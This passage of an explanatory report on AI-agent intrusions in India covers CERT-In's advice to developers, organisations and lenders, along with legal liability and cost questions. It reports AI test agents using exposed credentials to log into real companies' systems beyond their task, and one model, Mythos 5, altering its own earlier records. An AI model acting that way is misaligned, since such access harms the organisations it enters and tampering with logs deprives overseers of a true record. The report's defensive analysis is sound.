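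Percentages like Anthropic's are open to the objection that they count every step equally. Suppose an agent carries out 90 of an attack's 100 steps, which makes the attack 90% AI by a simple count. If 60 of those steps are scans that any hacking program would have run by itself, the model contributed only 30. The ten steps left to people may include choosing the victim and deciding to steal the data, without which there would have been no attack.

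Several security researchers made objections of this kind in 2025. Goodin (2025), in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, reports that some compared the AI to hacking programs such as Metasploit, which had been useful for some twenty years without transforming what attackers could do. They also noted that few of the 30 or so attacks had worked.

Some security companies and victims also have an incentive to exaggerate the role of AI. A company selling an AI security product benefits if AI attackers seem frightening. A lender that left a payment key in its code may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI for the theft than to admit that someone found the key.

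The comparison with older hacking programs was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Metasploit runs the attack that a person selects, and that person has to understand the result and select the next attack. In the newer tools, the model does most of this interpreting and selecting. The Cairn campaign, which involved 100 companies, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that agents rarely succeed.

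Defenders also don't need to know what share of the steps the agent carried out. If one criminal could break into two lenders a month with the old tools and can break into 20 with an agent, lenders face ten times as many break-ins from that criminal, even if a person still makes every important decision. Sceptics can fairly ask for evidence of such an increase, and CERT-In hasn't published any. A count of incidents wouldn't be enough, because it could also rise if more criminals joined in or more victims reported break-ins.

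The test agents' behaviour also weakens the sceptic's case. As far as anyone knows, nobody had chosen those Indian organisations as targets or given the agents credentials. The agents found exposed credentials and used them to get in, without a person deciding that they should. They didn't steal money, which requires accounts and accomplices.

The sceptic has a stronger case on the thefts from Indian lenders, since people could have done everything the police describe without agents. Records from one of the attackers' servers could show what a person typed, what the agent did next and how long each step took. CERT-In may have such records from its own threat hunting but has not published any.

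## What defenders, developers and financial firms were told to do

CERT-In's October 15 advice for AI developers covers test agents, and a criminal with a downloaded attack tool can ignore it. Its advice for other organisations works against both, because either could use a leaked key to get into the same database. In November CERT-In and I4C added advice for financial firms, much of it about limiting what a thief can take after getting in.

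| Measure | Who has to act | Against a test agent | Against a criminal's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests from live systems; restrict network access | AI developers | Keeps the agent away from real companies | No effect |
| Use fake credentials; block the reuse of other people's | AI developers | Stops the agent from logging in where it shouldn't | No effect |
| Notify victims and CERT-In | AI developers | Lets the victim close the gap | Helps if the victim closes the gap before a criminal finds it |
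| Find and replace exposed credentials | All organisations | Blocks one way in | Blocks one way in |
| Narrow cloud permissions | All organisations | Limits what the agent can read | Limits what the thief can reach |
| Remove unused applications | All organisations | Leaves fewer ways in | Leaves fewer ways in |
| Treat a breached system as compromised | All organisations | Shows whether anyone else got in the same way | Removes hidden access before a second attack |
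| Limit and check payments | Lenders and banks | Little use, since the test agents read records | Caps the theft |

### Advice for AI developers

Kanchwala reported that CERT-In told AI developers to isolate their tests from real organisations' systems and to limit what an agent can connect to. In a sealed test, an agent that goes beyond its task can reach only invented companies. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but this would have been true only if the network settings had cut them off from real systems.

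Some tests can't be sealed off from the internet. An agent looking for public figures on medicine spending, as in the Australian case, needs the public web. A developer can send its traffic through a gateway that lets it read pages but blocks logins. This would probably stop the agent from using a password it came across, but it wouldn't prevent it from reading a confidential file left on an open web page.

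CERT-In also recommended testing with fake credentials. A tester can plant a key that opens an imitation database and see whether an agent misuses it, without risking real customer records. CERT-In also advised developers to block the reuse of third-party credentials, meaning other people's keys that an agent finds. This responds to the disclosed cases, in which agents used the same exposed credential more than once. Such keys are hard to recognise, since many look like any other string of letters and digits, so it may be easier to let the agent use only credentials on the developer's own list.

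Giving each run a separate, short-lived identity lets the developer trace a strange connection to a particular agent and task. When the run ends, the identity's access expires. But the expiry affects only access that the developer issued. If an agent has found a shop's database key in public code, for example, the key works until the shop cancels it.

CERT-In wanted tamper-resistant logs, which neither the agent nor anyone else can secretly change afterwards. The precaution is reasonable, since Mythos 5 altered its earlier records in the British case. Victims that noticed nothing also depend on the developer's logs to find out what the agent read.

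Prompt notification is the only one of these measures that could also hinder criminals. If a developer tells a company that the developer's agent used a leaked key to get into the company's systems, the company may be able to cancel the key before a thief finds it.

### Advice for organisations

CERT-In told organisations to search their code and configuration files for exposed credentials and to replace any compromised keys. The New Indian Express reports that keys also turned up in the histories of public code repositories, which are easy to overlook. A programmer who notices a key in a public file will usually delete it, but the repository keeps the old version, and anyone can read it. The company therefore has to assume that somebody has copied the key and cancel it, so that an attacker can't use it to log in.

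Narrower cloud permissions limit what an intruder can reach after obtaining a key. If a hospital's appointment-reminder program can read only names, phone numbers and times, an intruder with its key gets the appointment list, which is still a breach, but needs another way to reach the medical records. Roles tend to be too broad because unnecessary permissions, unlike missing ones, don't produce error messages.

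Removing unused applications gives attackers fewer places to break in and may save money. The hard part is knowing they exist, especially if the person who set up a test site has left. In its May blueprint, CERT-In recommended that companies keep an inventory of everything they have connected to the internet and continuously monitor what outsiders can see.

CERT-In's April advice included multi-factor authentication on all internet-facing systems, according to Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert*. This stops an intruder who has an employee's password but not the employee's phone. It does little to protect the keys that programs use, because a program that sends loan instructions can't confirm a login on a phone. A bank can instead accept a key only from listed internet addresses, but the list has to be limited to the lender's own servers. In the Delhi cases, the lenders' firewalls allowed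 connections from all of a cloud company's addresses, and the thieves rented servers from that company.

Organisations that confirm unauthorised access should treat their systems as compromised until forensic checks show otherwise. This is sensible even when the intruder was a test agent, because the developer can explain what its own agent did but may not know whether anyone else found the same key. When the intruder was a criminal, the aim is to find any hidden access or stolen keys before a second attack.

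It is also the most disruptive measure, since a lender can't safely make loans through a system it doesn't trust. The blueprint recommends keeping backups that nobody can alter and practising how to restore them. But the malware in the Delhi cases sat in the lenders' systems for seven or eight days, so restoring the previous night's backup could have brought it back.

CERT-In also advised scanning again or hiring a penetration tester to check that a repair has worked. Five months later, it reported that attackers had returned to victims whose systems were incompletely repaired. The advice to check repairs was probably the most useful in the 38-page document for those victims.

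### Repair times and attacks that take hours

The blueprint gives organisations 12 hours to deal with the most urgent flaws and five days for those of high severity. The criminals in the October campaign needed a few hours from first access to final impact. The deadlines can still help against attacks that fast, because a lender that repairs a flaw in 12 hours is safe from a four-hour attack through that flaw if the attackers arrive after the repair.

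Suppose attackers reach a lender at a random moment in the week after a flaw becomes public, and the lender starts fixing it as soon as it is public. If the repair takes 12 hours, the attackers have a 7% chance of arriving first. The chance is 14% for a one-day repair, 43% for three days and 71% for five. These figures depend on how soon the attackers reach the lender, not on how long the attack takes. If they reach every vulnerable lender within a day, a 12-hour repair comes too late half the time and a five-day repair always does.

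A patch won't remove an intruder who is already inside. CERT-In therefore recommended "immediate containment" for flaws that attackers already exploit on internet-facing systems and the most valuable ones. The 12-hour limit applies to patching the flaw, reducing the risk or removing the exposure. Taking a server off the internet can take minutes. Where no patch exists, the options include isolating the system, restricting access, filtering incoming requests and switching off the affected feature. A lender could disable document uploads in its app for a day and continue lending, though this would annoy some customers.

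The blueprint also recommends a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each program. JSA notes that CERT-In wants similar lists for AI systems and cryptography. The software list is the most useful here because without it, a lender may spend much of its 12 hours finding out whether it has the faulty component.

CERT-In encouraged automated responses but wanted human approval for critical actions. Outside working hours, getting that approval could take longer than the theft. One solution is to let software stop payments but require a person to restart them, since a lender can resume payments after a two-hour pause but may never recover money sent to a mule account. Atul Arya, who runs the digital services firm Blackstraw, suggested a similar rule for companies' own AI agents. He told Business Standard that agents could act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo, but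 that "anything consequential or irreversible" needs human involvement.

### The November advice on payments

Ranjan reported that I4C and CERT-In asked financial firms to follow the May blueprint and added measures for payments. Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* lists them. Firms should keep a complete list of the APIs they use for payments, and remove or switch off any that are old, unused or only for testing. They should set limits per transaction and per day, verify the names and accounts of recipients, and watch for unusual transaction speed. The newspaper wrote that the advisory "directed" firms to do this, which is too strong a word for an advisory.

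The inventory helps firms find and remove unmonitored routes to money. For example, a payment API from a trial with a former partner bank may still work, and its key may be in a file no one has opened for two years.

A payment limit works even when detection is too slow, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the theft. Suppose a lender in Surat keeps ₹6 crore in its account and pays out about ₹40 lakh (₹4 million) in loans on a normal day. Thieves take over its payment API at eight on Friday evening, after the day's loans have gone out, and nobody checks the account until eight on Monday morning. Without a limit, they can take the whole ₹6 crore. With a daily limit of ₹50 lakh, they can take the remaining ₹10 lakh on Friday and ₹50 lakh each on Saturday, Sunday and early Monday, or ₹1.6 crore in total. The lender keeps nearly three quarters of its money. If it makes few weekend loans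 and sets the Saturday and Sunday limits at ₹10 lakh, the loss falls to ₹80 lakh.

The bank has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the lender's software can raise any limit enforced there. The bank should also be suspicious of a sudden request for a higher limit, and call the lender back on a number it already has. This will sometimes inconvenience an honest lender, for instance before Diwali, when many customers may want loans at once.

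Limits per transaction are weaker by themselves, because only a limit on the total restrains a thief who is willing to steal in small amounts. The Niyogin thieves took about ₹25 lakh per transfer on average. A cap of ₹5 lakh would have forced them to make at least 105 transfers instead of 21, giving the bank more chances to notice. But the Mumbai thieves made more than 700 transfers averaging less than $3,000, and the same cap would probably have stopped few of those transfers.

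Checking recipients addresses the trick in the Delhi cases, where thieves replaced borrowers' account numbers with those of mule accounts. If the loan is for Lakshmi Narayanan and the account belongs to Rohit Verma, the bank can hold the payment. The name has to come from a record the intruder couldn't change. Honest borrowers will sometimes fail the check too, because a bank may list a customer by initials where the loan application gives the full name.

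Monitoring the speed of payments means comparing it with the lender's usual pattern. One transfer every four minutes might be normal for a large app lender at noon but very odd for a small one at 3 a.m. The check is much more useful if it pauses suspicious payments automatically, since an emailed alert won't stop them when nobody is in the office to read it.

The advisory also asked banks' security, transaction monitoring and IT teams to work closely together. The security team may see a login from a new address while the monitoring team sees a burst of payments to new accounts. Either could have an innocent explanation, but together they are a good reason to stop the payments and phone the lender.

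### The duty to report

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the Information Technology Act and the rules and directions under it as the main legal basis for cybersecurity in India. CERT-In's direction of April 2022 gives an organisation six hours to report an incident after noticing it or hearing of it from someone else, including an AI developer. If an AI company writes to a firm in Pune at ten in the morning about an intrusion that happened months earlier, the firm has until four that afternoon to report it to CERT-In.

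The direction also requires organisations to keep system logs for 180 days. The Pune firm should therefore still have its August logs, which it could use to check part of the developer's account.

It is less clear whether the developer has to report, because the incident happened on someone else's systems. CERT-In called the developers' reports "voluntary", which suggests it didn't think the direction required them.

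Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), a law firm's note on the April advisory, argues that many companies' incident response plans are out of date. The plans assume that a company will face one incident at a time and have days to respond, and they bring in lawyers late. A lender may have to deal with CERT-In, its financial regulator, the police and its business partners all at once. The firm recommends retaining lawyers and forensic specialists in advance. Law firms benefit from this advice, but a lender that has to look for a forensic specialist during an incident will respond more slowly.

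Khaitan & Co also argues that ignoring an advisory is riskier than its legal status suggests, because regulators increasingly use such advisories as benchmarks and CERT-In has previously required organisations to show that they followed them. A lender that leaves a test site open after October 15 may therefore find it harder to argue that its security was reasonable.

### Unauthorised access with and without dishonesty

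Under section 43 of the Information Technology Act, anyone who accesses a computer or copies data from it without permission from its owner or the person in charge of it is liable to compensate the person affected. The victim doesn't have to prove dishonesty. Section 66 makes the same acts a crime when someone does them "dishonestly or fraudulently", punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₹5 lakh, or both. Acting dishonestly means intending a wrongful gain for one person or a wrongful loss for another.

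The thieves fall under both sections. Using an AI agent is no defence, because they chose to use it and wanted the money. A penetration tester who stays within the contract has the owner's permission, so neither section applies.

For test agents, section 43 is the more likely basis for a claim, though the claim isn't certain to succeed. The section applies to a "person", which an agent is not, so a court would have to treat the agent's access as the developer's. Section 11 of the Act is a partial precedent, because it attributes an electronic record to a sender who had a system programmed to send it automatically. That rule covers messages, but a court might apply the same reasoning to a login.

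The compensation could be small if the agent only read some records and the developer then deleted its copies. The victim would also need to know whom to sue, and CERT-In has not published the developers' names. A developer abroad could still be liable, since section 75 extends the Act to conduct outside India that involves a computer in India. An Indian company that keeps its data on rented servers in Singapore may have a harder case.

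Section 66 probably doesn't cover a developer whose test went wrong, even through serious carelessness, because recklessness is different from intending a wrongful loss. The company might have to pay compensation, but its staff would be unlikely to go to prison under this section. The same may be true of a researcher who probes companies' systems without permission to publish the results.

### Data protection

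The test agents read personal data, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 will require organisations to tell a new Data Protection Board and the people affected about a breach. But under the timetable that the government published in November 2025, the Act's core obligations begin in May 2027, so nobody had a right under the Act to be told about the intrusions that CERT-In reported in October. In May 2026, Khaitan & Co still described those obligations as not yet enforced.

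Until then, rules from 2011 apply. They mostly cover sensitive personal data, such as passwords, health records and financial details. The law firm CMS notes that they require reasonable security practices and apply to all companies, including sole proprietorships. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act also requires a company to pay compensation when its negligence in protecting such data causes someone a wrongful loss. A borrower whose bank details leak from a lender may therefore have a claim, but someone whose name and address leak from a furniture shop probably doesn't.

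### Comments from the security industry

Most of the experts reporters quoted on the October advisory work for companies that sell security products. Sunil Sharma of the British security vendor Sophos told Business Standard that organisations should treat each AI agent as a separate identity, give it only the access it needs, keep logs and isolate testing from live systems. Jaydeep Singh of Kaspersky, another vendor, said companies should treat AI agents as part of their attack surface "from day one", Kanchwala reported.

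This advice is reasonable for a company that uses AI agents, and the May blueprint has a section on the same subject. But the advice mostly addresses a different problem from the one CERT-In reported, which was agents run by outsiders. A lender with no AI agents of its own was just as exposed to those.

Sharma's suggestion to test incident response at 2 a.m. is more relevant to the thefts. A lender can phone its bank's emergency number at that hour and check whether anyone answers who can block its payments. One person can run this test without buying anything from Sophos.

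### Can small lenders afford this?

Small firms often lack advanced security resources, as Dhanam Online pointed out in April. CERT-In's April advice for them concentrated on basics such as secure settings, prompt patching and quickly reporting anything suspicious, and it has published a separate list of 15 "elemental" controls for small firms. Still, a lender with 30 employees would struggle to follow the whole May blueprint, which includes regular attack simulations and several kinds of bills of materials.

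The most useful measures take little money or time. Free programs can search code for keys, and switching off an old test site takes an afternoon once somebody has found it. Setting a daily payment limit may take only a call to the bank.

Monitoring for attacks around the clock is much more expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes about five employees once holidays and illness are included. At an assumed cost of ₹8 lakh each, that comes to ₹40 lakh a year. India has roughly 9,000 registered NBFCs. If each of the 150 complaints in three months came from a different one, and the thefts continued at that rate, an NBFC's chance of a theft in a year would be nearly 7%. With an average loss of ₹2 crore, the expected loss would be about ₹13 lakh a year, a third of the cost of round-the-clock monitoring.

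This calculation is crude. Lenders that pay out through apps probably face a higher risk than the average NBFC, and a ₹2 crore loss could close a small lender, so it is worth paying more than ₹13 lakh to avoid. But the calculation suggests that small lenders should start with limits and automatic pauses, and share the cost if they want monitoring.

CERT-In offers some help for free. It runs training, exercises and a platform for sharing threat information, according to the Press Information Bureau. Lenders could have received technical traces of the October attackers through that platform, even though the advisory contained none. Suppliers could do more, because a company that sells loan software to 40 lenders can fix a flaw once for all of them.

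Forensic checks are harder to make cheap because a specialist has to examine each affected system. The lender also has to pay just after losing money, when it may have stopped lending. It will be tempted to change the password and reopen, which leads to the incomplete repairs that CERT-In described. Lenders could pay into a common fund for these checks, or banks could require a clean result before reconnecting a lender's payment API. Requiring a clean result would also protect the bank, but a small lender might then hesitate to tell its bank about a break-in.
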